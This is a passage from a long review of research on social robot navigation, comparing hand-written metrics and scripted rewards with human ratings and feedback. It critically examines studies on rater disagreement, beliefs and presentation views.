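Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger sample of 4,427 robot trajectories for *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. Of these, 182 were real and the rest simulated. They showed the trajectories to raters as videos from above, each with a randomly generated description of the robot's task. Raters moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) through fair (0.5) to "extremely good" (1).

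To check consistency, the researchers gave every rater the same 15 control questions and repeated five of them. Of the 49 raters, 34 answered all of these. The researchers then removed raters who contradicted themselves too much or whose ratings were too far from the average, which left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories.

Removing careless raters makes the data more reliable, but someone who consistently wants the robot to keep moving when most people want it to wait could also fail the second check. The remaining ratings are easier to predict than those of the original 49 people, partly because the researchers excluded some of the disagreement.

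The researchers fitted a neural network to 90% of the trajectories and kept 5% for a final test. The network takes in the robot's movement step by step and gives the whole run a single score. Its inputs also include many hand-written measures and numbers for things like urgency and risk, which a language model estimated from the task description. The researchers compared the human scores on the test trajectories with the network's scores and with those from individual formulas. A Pearson correlation measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line, and a Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the runs.

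| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Intrusions within 0.6 m | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Intrusions within 0.8 m | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Total change of heading | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Learned metric | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Runs with more intrusion got lower ratings, as expected. But a straight-line prediction from intrusion would account for only 10% of the variation in ratings at 0.4 metres and 3% at 0.8 metres, compared with 64% for the learned metric (these figures are squared Pearson correlations). The closest distance ranks the runs moderately well even though its Pearson correlation is almost zero, probably because half a metre matters a great deal when the robot is very close and hardly at all when it is three metres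 away.

Noise in people's ratings can't be the main reason the single formulas did poorly. The learned metric predicted the same ratings fairly well, which would have been impossible if they were mostly noise.

The comparison still somewhat favors the network, because it combines dozens of measures while each formula is tested alone. A weighted sum of the formulas, fitted to the same ratings, would be a fairer comparison. The hand-written measures were also among the network's most useful inputs. Removing the intrusion measures raised its average error from 0.160 to 0.191, and removing the collision measures raised it by about as much. So the formulas do measure things that people care about, but the researchers needed people's ratings to find out how to combine them.

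An average error of 0.16 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, because it could move a "fair" run about a third of the way to "extremely good". The network's average error was only 0.053 on the control questions, which the researchers kept out of the training data. For those questions, they compared its predictions with the mean score of many raters, whereas most test trajectories presumably had a single rater's score. The network therefore seems to predict the average opinion better than one person's. Because the researchers split the data by trajectory, not by rater, the test measures how well the network predicts scores for new runs, but not for new raters.

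The network's scores also depended on the robot's errand. When the researchers specified a restaurant robot looking for a fire extinguisher, the network gave the slowest runs scores close to zero. It penalised slowness less for an office robot checking who was in that day. But removing urgency and preferred speed from the inputs raised the error on the test data only from 0.160 to 0.162, so these examples suggest what such a metric could do but are weaker evidence of why this one was accurate.

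### Better predictions without more comfort

Engineers also use formulas to judge parts of a robot's software, assuming that better parts make for a better experience. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for software that predicts where people will walk. The standard measure of such software is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions.

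The final data came from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Participants worked in pairs, building block towers at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables and kept crossing their paths. Each pair did five rounds. The robot ignored people in one round, and in the others it predicted their movements in one of four ways, from assuming they would stand still to using a neural network. After each round, participants rated their discomfort and workload.

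When prediction error was lower, people walked more smoothly, speeding up and slowing down less, but lower error had no significant link with their discomfort or perceived workload. Someone who measured only how people moved would have concluded that better predictions improved their experience, which their ratings did not show.

Stratton and colleagues found a likely explanation in the measure itself, because predictions with the same average error can be wrong in very different ways. If the software's prediction is half a metre off because it underestimates someone's walking speed, the robot may try to cross in front of them and end up in their way. A half-metre error in the other direction might only make the robot wait too long.

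People's movements were also a poor guide to their comfort. Participants walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and some found it more predictable, but they reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the neural network. In Toulouse, faster and more direct driving was associated with more discomfort, although engineers usually count speed and directness as good performance.

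Prediction might still matter for comfort, even though the study found no significant link. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and a mistake by a faster robot might bother people more. The effect could also have been too small to detect with 80 people.

### What defenders of formulas can reply

Defenders can answer that formulas don't need to match people's opinions closely to be useful. Francis and colleagues recommend using them in simulation to filter out bad controllers before a robot meets anyone, then using surveys to judge how considerate the remaining controllers are. This reply holds for obvious failures, which researchers can identify without a questionnaire. In the 320 runs of *RESONATE*, the robot hit a person 7 times and an obstacle 8 times, ran out of time 24 times and failed to navigate 3 times.

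But hand-written measures work best as a filter for failures that everyone agrees on. Ranking the controllers for the narrow turn by how much distance they kept would have put the lowest-rated one first. Even a collision count depends on who is near the robot. Francis and colleagues report that some robots had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way.

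The other main reply is that people who watch an animation from above don't share a space with the robot. Trepella and colleagues concede this about their survey, though they argue that the view from above made speeds and distances easy to judge. In *Point of View* (2026), participants judged identical robot trajectories differently depending on the position they saw them from. They perceived a lot of discomfort from the position of the person nearest the robot, while the robot seemed to keep a comfortable distance from the position of the person farthest away. A formula might therefore agree better with pedestrians than with people who watch a screen.

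The studies in which people met a real robot give this reply only limited support. Distance was associated with perceived safety in those studies, but people rated robots differently even when the distances were nearly equal, and the researchers still couldn't explain what made a movement feel smooth. The objection also applies to the learned metric of Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, because their raters watched from above too. The metric's correlation of 0.80 shows that it can predict video viewers' ratings, but researchers would have to collect ratings from people in the robot's path to find out whether it can predict theirs.

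## Training on real feedback compared with training on heuristic feedback

A formula can match people's ratings poorly and still train a robot well, because training only needs a signal that pushes behaviour in the right direction. Several groups have tested this by training some agents on people's feedback and others on a designer's rule. They nearly always compared the agents using a score that a program can compute, such as how often the agent reached its goal, which limits what their results can show about comfort.

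### Fifty untrained raters

For their 2024 maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm. Most earlier studies of live feedback had used fewer than ten raters, often including the system's own designers. The agents hunted for treasure, played a simple bowling game, and played hide-and-seek, in which they had to catch a hider that moved away when they came near. In the treasure and hide-and-seek mazes, the agent had an overhead map showing only the parts it had already seen. It chose where to go next, and a separate planner steered it there. Each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds.

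The ratings didn't replace the task's own reward. At every step, the agent received

reward = rater's feedback + task reward

Ratings ran from −1 to 1 and each step subtracted 1 point, so even the highest rating only brought a step's total to zero. An agent therefore couldn't gain points by collecting praise instead of looking for the treasure. To allow for reaction time, the researchers applied each rating to what the agent had been doing one second earlier. They chose that delay by trying the task themselves, so it may have been wrong for slower or faster raters.

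One set of comparison agents learned from the task reward alone. A second set learned only from the ratings, using an updated version of TAMER. A third set learned from the expert-written rule for exploring and approaching the target.

In the mazes, the 15 raters who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained agents with success rates up to 30% higher than those of agents trained on the task reward alone, and up to 50% higher than those of agents trained with TAMER. Their agents matched the ones trained on the task reward in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 raters, success rates were still up to 40 percentage points higher than TAMER's. TAMER's low success rates suggest that ratings alone weren't enough, although TAMER also ignores future rewards, which may have mattered just as much. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

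As Zhang and colleagues had expected, the agents trained by people still did worse than those trained on the expert's rule, which has no noise or delay.

Much of what people taught the agents was how to search. After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents were uncovering the maze faster than the unguided ones. By the end of training, both groups explored at a similar rate, so the feedback had helped the guided agents learn to search sooner, but the unguided agents learned to do it anyway.

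The cognitive tests give another clue to what the feedback was doing. Before training, every rater took six short tests, such as predicting where a moving ball would be a second later. Raters with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the best predictors were two tests of mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together. Quick reflexes went with better results in hide-and-seek, probably because quick ratings landed on the right moves. (The paper misprints the strength of the overall correlation, so it's hard to say how close the link was.)

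A link between spatial skill and better feedback makes sense if the rater is a teacher, because someone who can picture the maze will see sooner whether a turn was useful. But a resident who is bad at rotating shapes can judge just as well whether a robot came too close to them. If spatial skill makes feedback better, the feedback is probably conveying knowledge about the task rather than a preference.

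### Ratings that drift

A year later, two members of the same team reused these recordings for *Pref-GUIDE*. They suspected that raters had changed their standards during the session. A rater might at first praise an agent for wandering into new corridors, then later mark it down for the same thing because by then it should be heading for the treasure.

To check, they used an image-recognition network to turn each short stretch of play into a list of numbers, then plotted the stretches so that similar ones lay close together. Neighbouring points often had very different ratings. They also searched for nearly identical scenes at least 100 steps apart and found some that the same person had rated very differently. The pattern was clear in the two mazes and weaker in bowling.

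This is good evidence that people were inconsistent, but not necessarily that their standards drifted. A rater might have been distracted, or had a reason the images don't show, such as knowing that the agent had already searched that corridor. If standards drift, ratings of similar scenes should differ more the further apart in time they are, but the plots don't separate pairs that are seconds apart from pairs that are minutes apart.

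For a better test, the researchers slid a five-second window along the session and compared only ratings that fell inside the same window. If a rater has become half a point stricter since the start, both ratings in a late window are half a point lower, so the comparison comes out the same. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, that threshold is 0.1, so 0.50 and 0.57 tie, but 0.65 beats 0.50.

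This also produces far more training data. At about two ratings per second, ten minutes gives roughly 1,200 ratings. A window holds ten ratings, and pairing each rating with the nine that follow it gives nearly 10,800 comparisons. Most ratings appear in 18 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent.

When the researchers compared ratings from across the whole session instead, the resulting agents did worse. Purely random errors would be equally common within a window and across the session, so this result supports the idea of drift. It isn't conclusive, because two moments a few seconds apart usually come from the same attempt in the same maze, which could also make them easier to compare. Removing the margin for ties also made the agents worse.

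Windows can correct only for drift that moves all of a rater's scores up or down together. If someone prefers exploring at the start and heading straight on at the end, windows from the two periods will yield opposite preferences. A model would then need the agent's progress as an input, as with other policy-dependent feedback.

How much the method helped depended on the raters. With the 15 raters who had the best test scores, agents trained on these comparisons did significantly better in all three games than agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which predicts the ratings themselves. With all 50 raters, they did slightly worse than Zhang and colleagues' agents in the treasure maze. Even with this method, training on a single person's ratings did not reliably beat the older method, let alone the expert's rule.

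### Fifty models that vote

Combining the ratings of all 50 raters did beat the expert's rule. The researchers first trained a separate reward model for each rater, then used all 50 models to compare each pair of stretches. Each model scored a pair 1 if it gave the first stretch a higher reward, 0 if it gave the second a higher reward, and ½ if the two rewards were nearly equal. The average score became the label. For example, if 30 models score a pair 1, 10 score it 0 and 10 score it ½, the label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7.

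A new reward model learned from these labels. Agents that had already received ten minutes of live feedback then trained on this model, for 50 more minutes in the mazes. They did best in every game, and in both mazes they overtook agents trained on the expert's rule, which was supposed to be the upper bound. *Pref-GUIDE* shows these results as learning curves averaged over five runs and doesn't give a number for the size of the lead.

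Agents did less well in the mazes when the researchers pooled everyone's comparisons and trained a single model on them, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. They suggest that the pool contained conflicting labels for similar behaviour. Agents also did worse when the researchers replaced each average vote with the majority's choice, which made 26 votes out of 50 count as much as 50 out of 50.

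Raters with low test scores were also useful. In hide-and-seek, models of the top 15 raters supplied 30.96% of the winning votes, and models of the bottom 15 28.96%. Each group cast the same number of votes, so the high scorers' models voted with the majority only about 7% more often. Most people seem to have taught roughly the same thing once a model had smoothed out their ratings.

Only one person had rated each stretch of play, so the other 49 votes were predictions of what people would have thought of behaviour they never saw. The strongest result in these mazes therefore came from predicted feedback, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop asking people after a while. But the models were trained on 500 minutes of people's ratings, and they made their predictions in the same mazes where those ratings were collected.

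### People and programs as teachers

In an older set of experiments, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human feedback with scripted feedback on eight simulated robots. People made 700 comparisons for each robot, and a program made 350, 700 or 1,400. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a scripted one and equally useful. In Atari games, training on 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 3,300 scripted ones.

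People could hardly have done much better than the program on most of these tasks, because the program never made a mistake and the researchers scored the finished agents with the same reward it used to give feedback. Under that scoring, a person who preferred a slightly slower but steadier walk would have counted as a worse teacher.

People's labels worked significantly better than the program's for only one of the robots, the Ant, which has four legs and has to run to the right. The instructions told raters to put standing upright first and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The task's reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful while the robot was learning. The racing game Enduro seems to be another case where people's labels helped more. Agents that explore at random rarely overtake another car, so they seldom score, but people rewarded any progress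 towards overtaking.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The Ant result is also weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems, because the raters applied a priority that the researchers had written down for them. A program that put standing upright first might have done just as well.

People also miss things that a program can measure. The robots' original rewards included a penalty for high force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters couldn't see force in a video.

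*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared the researchers' labels for pairs of three-second clips with those of a program (a scripted teacher). The labels often differed in every group of tasks. In one pair, a four-legged robot was crossing a maze. The program labelled the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal as better, although the robot had flipped over. The researchers preferred the other clip. In another pair, the program's label did not take into account that a walking robot was falling.

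They then trained agents on both sets of labels, using three kinds of reward model. The simplest scores each step on its own, and the second also uses earlier steps. The third, their own Preference Transformer, uses earlier steps too and learns to give more weight to decisive moments such as a fall. The table shows average scores for walking and hopping robots, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and success rates for a robot arm.

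| Reward model | Walking and hopping, scripted labels | Walking and hopping, human labels | Robot arm, scripted labels | Robot arm, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step on its own | 80 | 62 | 77% | 73% |
| Earlier steps included | 86 | 71 | 73% | 69% |
| Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 | 78% | 75% |

For the walking and hopping robots, the second model scores highest with scripted labels but 13 points below the Preference Transformer with human labels. Testing the three models only with scripted labels might therefore lead someone to choose the wrong one for use with people. The exact order is uncertain because scores for some hopping tasks had standard deviations of more than 30 points between runs.

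Human labels have an advantage over heuristics even when researchers have told the raters what to look for. Kim and colleagues had decided beforehand to mark down a maze robot that fell, hovered or went the wrong way, even if it ended up closer to the goal. A programmer could add a penalty for being upside down, but raters also had to mark down a robot that "walks abnormally", for example by slipping or walking on one leg. People can apply that instruction to kinds of abnormal walking that nobody listed, while a programmer would first have to define abnormal walking.

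The table leaves out the maze scores because they are hard to interpret. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found a bug in the standard software for this task. The recorded runs head for goals that change from one attempt to the next, but the test always uses the same goal. Correcting it lowered one widely used algorithm's score in a medium-sized maze from 62.0 to 1.5. The bug doesn't affect the flipped robot example, because flipping over is a failure wherever the goal is.

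An and colleagues also warned that human and scripted preferences "should not be treated interchangeably", but their evidence for this is thin. They trained agents on both kinds of label with three methods. Two gave similar results with either kind, while the third did much worse with scripted labels.

That drop is the opposite of the one in the table, where the two simpler models did worse with human labels. If human labels were just scripted labels with more mistakes, models should never learn better from them. So the two studies together support the warning better than either does alone, although in both the labelers were researchers who knew the tasks well.

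### Preferring the clip with the lower score

In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm learning to open a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total. The researchers explain that a movement can score well but look clumsy or indirect to a viewer.

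If seeing the scores influenced the volunteers, it presumably made them more likely to agree with the scores, so their disagreement is stronger evidence that their preferences differed from the scores. But Cao and colleagues give an example of this disagreement and don't count how often it happened. Their study shows that people sometimes reject the higher-scoring movement even when they can see the scores, but it doesn't show how much a robot trained on the scores alone would get wrong.

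The main purpose of the study was to combine a rule with feedback:

reward = designer's rule + learned correction

In the window task, the rule's value was minus the distance between the robot's hand and the object it had to move. A neural network learned from 400 human comparisons what to add to or subtract from that value. This robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with the same number of comparisons but no starting rule.

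In tests with scripted labels, robots trained only on a designer's rule never got above 60% success on two tasks. Adding the correction raised this to 100%. The rule also protects against bad labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, robots trained with a standard method pressed a button successfully in 16% of runs, compared with 98.8% for robots trained with the rule and the correction together. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2.3% and 46%.

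A bad rule can do harm, though. When the researchers reversed the sign of the rule, so that it rewarded the robot for moving away, the robot still learned to press the button, but it learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than with no rule. They also asked GPT-5, a language model, to write a reward for a walking robot. Its rule gives half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height, so the correction had to cancel part of the rule before the robot would walk.

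For a delivery robot, this suggests that the designer should specify what everyone agrees on, such as getting to the door, and use people's answers to correct how the robot gets there. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they added ratings to the treasure reward. Neither experiment strictly compares human feedback with rules, because the agents that learned from people also had a rule.

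### Why a learned reward can beat a written one

The 50 raters in the voting experiment may have known something that the expert had left out, but the result does not prove it, because a learned reward can beat a written one even when it is trained without human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained on 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than robots trained directly on the reward used to generate those labels, even though the labels added no information. The researchers explain that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes it easier to learn from. Kim and colleagues got a similar result on one hopping task, where the Preference Transformer scored 94 with scripted labels, compared with 83 for training on the true reward.

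The training method can also matter more than the signal. An and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to handle a pen, using 100 human comparisons and a method that adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. Their method averaged 75.7, while the better of two standard methods averaged 52.6 even though it had access to the true reward. The researchers suspect that the standard methods struggle with so many possible movements, a problem unrelated to human preferences.

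So the voting experiment needs another control, in which 50 scripted teachers give ratings based on the expert's reward, each with its own errors and delays, and those ratings go through the same windows and votes. If agents trained this way also outperformed agents trained directly on the expert's reward, the procedure would explain the improvement. If they did worse than the agents trained on people's ratings, that would be good evidence that the raters had noticed something useful that the expert's reward missed.

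The comparison also tested only one expert-written reward, which a designer could probably improve. The simulator stores the treasure's position, so a program could calculate the shortest route from every point in the maze and reward the agent for progress along it. If this bonus were written as a difference of potentials, it wouldn't change which policy is best. Designers normally revise their rewards by trial and error, and a fair comparison would give them as many hours as the raters had. The experiment shows only that 50 people's pooled ratings beat this particular rule, not that they beat rules in general.

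The experiments score an agent on whether it finds the treasure in time, so one that scrapes along every wall can score the same as one that moves gracefully. They show that untrained people can teach a robot to do a task, and that a model can keep supplying feedback after they leave, but not that the model has learned how people want a robot to move. Even if training on real feedback beat training on the best possible rule, this score would not show that. The small study by Wang and colleagues, in which people rated a real robot they had walked around, is closer to what a building manager would need to know.

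Voting might also work less well in a hallway than in the maze. Outvoting a maze rater who wrongly praises the agent for walking away from the treasure improves the feedback. But the third of a building's residents who never want the early lane change are right about their own preferences, and a vote would treat their answers as errors.

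## How feedback varies with the person, their beliefs and the way of asking

Suppose two residents watch the robot stop for someone in the corridor, and one rates the stop as good while the other rates it as bad. They may have different tastes, with one liking a robot that visibly gives way and the other preferring that it keep moving. One may have made an error, such as pressing the wrong button. Or one may have misunderstood what happened and believe that the robot stopped because it had broken down.

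If residents really have different tastes, a single fixed rule will annoy some of them. Differences in their answers that come from errors or misunderstandings don't count against a fixed rule, and they weaken the case for asking. An answer that would change tomorrow, or after the resident learned how well the robot brakes, doesn't reveal a settled preference.

### Experts who disagree about a wheelchair

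Experts also disagree. For *Missteps in Robot Social Navigation*, Sutcliffe, Pineau and Tenenholtz (2015) filmed a powered wheelchair moving among three actors in a hallway while its driver deliberately varied its behaviour. Eight experienced roboticists then watched 70 pairs of films and picked the better behaviour in each pair, or reported no significant difference.

On average, the more popular film in a pair got 77.4% of the votes, or about six out of eight. Eight random votes would give an average majority of about 64%, so the experts shared some standards. But Sutcliffe and colleagues concluded that the experts had no clear consensus on what good behaviour is.

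A simple formula still predicted the votes fairly well. It used the wheelchair's turning speed, turning acceleration and distance from people, with weights fitted to the votes. It matched 72.5% of the votes on pairs kept out of the fitting, though its accuracy varied widely between test sets. The formula gives the same answer whoever is voting, so it could hardly have matched more than 77.4%. A model could do better only if it used information about which expert was voting and the dissenters had consistent tastes. The experts judged each pair only once, so it is unclear from the study whether the minority held a different view or would have switched sides if asked again.

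Some differences between people are probably stable. *PopNavShift* (2026) cites research on cultural differences in the distance people keep from humanoid robots, and a comparison of how people in the United States and Israel avoid collisions. Shiba and colleagues reduced such differences by recruiting only people who had lived in Japan for at least a year and knew its traffic rules. Their robot moved to the left, as people in Japan expect, which might confuse a visitor used to keeping right. Their participants still disagreed about the blind corner, where some preferred to give way to the robot.

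People's attitudes to robots can also affect their ratings. The 24 participants in *Point of View* filled in a questionnaire before they watched a robot pass in virtual reality. Their anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation in how sociable they found the robot, though with so few people the true figure could be quite different. Anxiety was not significantly linked to how disturbing they found it. Ratings of how friendly a robot seems may therefore depend a good deal on the rater, which makes them less informative about the robot.

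### Predicting a rating from a questionnaire

If personal characteristics affect ratings, a robot might be able to predict a stranger's feedback from a few facts about them. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 46 people passing through the atrium of a university building. Participants watched a simulated robot arm assemble nuts and prepare coffee, rather than a robot navigating. The arm paused after every 30 actions, and participants had five seconds to click one of five emoji, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

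The participants had answered 28 questions beforehand about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. The researchers left out age, gender and cultural background to avoid contributing to discrimination, although they thought these were very likely to influence feedback.

The researchers also calculated a task reward for each stretch of behaviour, using a reward function derived from expert demonstrations. They then trained neural networks to predict people's ratings, with and without the questionnaire answers as input. The table shows how often the predictions were right. The last column leaves out neutral ratings.

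| Information used | Five-point rating | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 20% | 50% |
| Task reward | 32.59% | 79.35% |
| Task reward and questionnaire | 55.83% | 87.03% |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from what the questionnaire measures. Fang and colleagues split their 4,655 ratings at random, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. Each person gave about 100 ratings, so the model was trained on roughly 90 ratings from each person and tested on the other 10. Two people are unlikely to have given the same 28 answers, so the model could use the answers to identify each person. It could then learn that a particular person usually clicks "satisfied" without learning anything about how experience or personality affects ratings.

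*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this example, because one patient walks faster than one of the healthy people. But a program trained on nine recordings of the slower healthy person can match the tenth to them by its speed and give the right diagnosis.

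They found the same effect in real data when they trained a program to recognise activities such as sitting and climbing stairs from phone sensors. With random splits, its error rate was about 2%. For people not in its training data, it was 27% when the data came from two people and still about 7% with thirty. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* also reports that random splits can make a model look much more accurate than it is for new people.

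*CHARM* is therefore good evidence that people have individual rating habits, which a model can learn from about 90 ratings per person. That could be useful for an operator who works with the same robot for weeks. *CHARM* is weak evidence that a questionnaire helps to predict the next passer-by's ratings. To test that, the researchers could leave out all of one person's ratings, train on everyone else's, and repeat this for each person. They could also replace each person's questionnaire answers with an arbitrary number. If the number improved the predictions just as much, the answers themselves would have added nothing.

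Taken separately, experience with robots and education each correlate only weakly with how often people's ratings matched the task reward (positive, neutral or negative). The correlation was 0.25 for experience and 0.16 for education, and with 46 people it has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant. Fang and colleagues call this match "accuracy", but someone who disagrees with a reward derived from experts may simply have different preferences.

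### Beliefs about how the world works

A misunderstanding can change people's feedback even when their goal stays the same. Shaheen, West and Zhang showed this in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Participants helped to plan routes on a grid for Elfie, a cartoon elf who has to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. Some read that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, while others read that the ground was extremely slippery. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't check what they had read.

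They then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, and gave feedback on planned routes in three ways:

- choosing between two routes
- dragging points on a route to correct it
- placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan, a variation on an off switch

The researchers measured how closely this feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground. The warning moved the feedback towards those routes by about one standard deviation, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer shouldn't expect to avoid this effect by switching from comparisons to corrections.

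An algorithm could mistake a rater's false belief for a preference. In the scoring used to design the maps, a step loses 1 point and a fall loses 100. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from a neighbouring tile, so crossing one such tile loses about 33 points on average. An eight-step detour is well worth taking there, but on stable ground it wastes 8 points. Suppose a rater favours the detour because they wrongly believe the ground is slippery. If the algorithm is designed as if the rater knew the ground was stable, it can only attribute that choice to a preference. It might infer that the rater would give up at least 8 points to avoid edges, or likes long walks, and Elfie would keep taking unnecessary detours.

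The researchers estimate that participants' beliefs about slipping account for about 55% of the shift with the grass pictures and a third with the ice pictures. These shares are less certain than the overall effect because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the beliefs. Some participants may have given the feedback they thought the researchers wanted.

Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions were also more drastic than most real misunderstandings. Residents who see a delivery robot every day could learn how well it brakes. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would correct their belief. For example, a resident who always steps into a doorway won't find out that the robot would have stopped.

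### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether people's feedback also depends on how capable they think the robot is. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the traffic rules and overtaking safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip showed a faster drive and the other a more cautious one.

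The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, after removing those who failed attention checks. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe drive, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so the effect on less confident answers is unknown.

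A low opinion of the robot may be correct, unlike a false belief about slippery ground, and Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should take the robot's limits into account. They simulated a robot that sometimes moved at random on a grid with two cliffs. A simulated rater assumed a certain rate of random moves when judging the robot's routes. The table shows the average total reward after training.

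| Rater's assumption | Robot that never moves at random | Robot that moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves at random | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| Moves at random half the time | 3.47 | −7.36 |

In both columns, the robot did better when the rater was right about its skill. When the rater assumed too much skill, the clumsy robot learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. The pattern mostly held at noise levels in between, but a robot that moved at random a tenth of the time did best when the rater assumed it never moved at random.

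They also proved a limit on the damage in a simplified case with noise-free comparisons of single steps. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is again the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost up to 10 points, because the robot may repeat the bad choice every time it comes back to the same situation.

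A resident who sees the robot hit a door frame may reasonably want it to leave more room. But if engineers then fix the fault, a model trained on the resident's answers will keep the robot too cautious until someone asks the resident again.

### The same path in a headset and on a screen

Answers can also depend on how researchers show the robot. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare 25 pairs of simulated paths past a standing person. Each participant judged the same pairs in a virtual reality headset, in a first-person video and in a video from above, for a total of 2,325 answers.

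Participants gave the same answer in the headset as in the overhead video for 69.2% of pairs, and the same answer in the headset as in the first-person video for 68.6%. The two kinds of video agreed for 67.0%. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the view. But nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so some or all of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, two answers agree with probability

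q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.81 this is about 0.69, so a rater who picks the other path about one time in five, whatever the view, would produce the same result. Answers from the headset and the first-person video agreed no more often than answers from the headset and the overhead video, even though the headset and the first-person video both show the robot from the person's position. This also suggests that inconsistency explains many of the changes.

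The direction of the changes is better evidence that the view matters. When people changed their minds, they tended to choose shorter, more direct paths on a flat screen, sometimes with the robot closer to the person. In the headset they accepted more curved paths that left the person more room. Random errors wouldn't favour one direction, though the researchers didn't test whether this pattern was statistically significant.

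They then trained a reward model on the answers from each view and used it to train a robot. The learned reward had a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary task reward a weight of 0.8. All the robots reached the goal in 94% to 95% of 1,000 test runs, but they moved differently:

| Source of the answers | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s |
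| Video from above | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s |
| None (task reward only) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s |

The robot trained on answers from the headset left 13 centimetres more room than the one trained on answers from the overhead video, which fits how people's choices changed. But the robot trained on answers from the first-person video took the longest paths, even though people tended to prefer shorter paths in that view than in the headset. So some of the differences may come from chance in training rather than the answers. Training several robots on each set of answers would show how much the results vary by chance.

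Participants were more confident in their judgements with the headset, and 81.2% ranked it the most useful of the three views for rating the robot. But confident judgements can still be inaccurate. To find out which view gives the most accurate judgements, researchers would have to compare those from all three with the judgements of people who met a real robot.

The effect of the view can also depend on the question. In *Point of View*, participants found the same paths significantly more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above, but not significantly less sociable. Having the robot nod as it approached raised the average sociability rating from the nearest pedestrian's position from 3.50 to 4.48 out of 7, but didn't significantly change how disturbing the robot seemed. A designer who asked only about sociability might wrongly conclude that a nod makes up for passing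 too close.

The wording of a comparison question can change people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes an experiment in which people learned how many points each event in a delivery game was worth, then compared paths. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question shifted answers towards the path that had collected more points so far. The shift was small and only nine people answered each question, but everyone had learned the same points, so the wording had changed how people used them. In another version of the game, a question designed to encourage one way of judging paths significantly encouraged a different one. Designers therefore have to test a new wording on people before relying on it.

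### What more data can cure

More answers help with some causes of disagreement and not with others:

| Cause | If the same person answers again | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes | Usually the same answer | Separate settings, or a decision about whose wishes count |
| Error | Sometimes a different answer | More answers |
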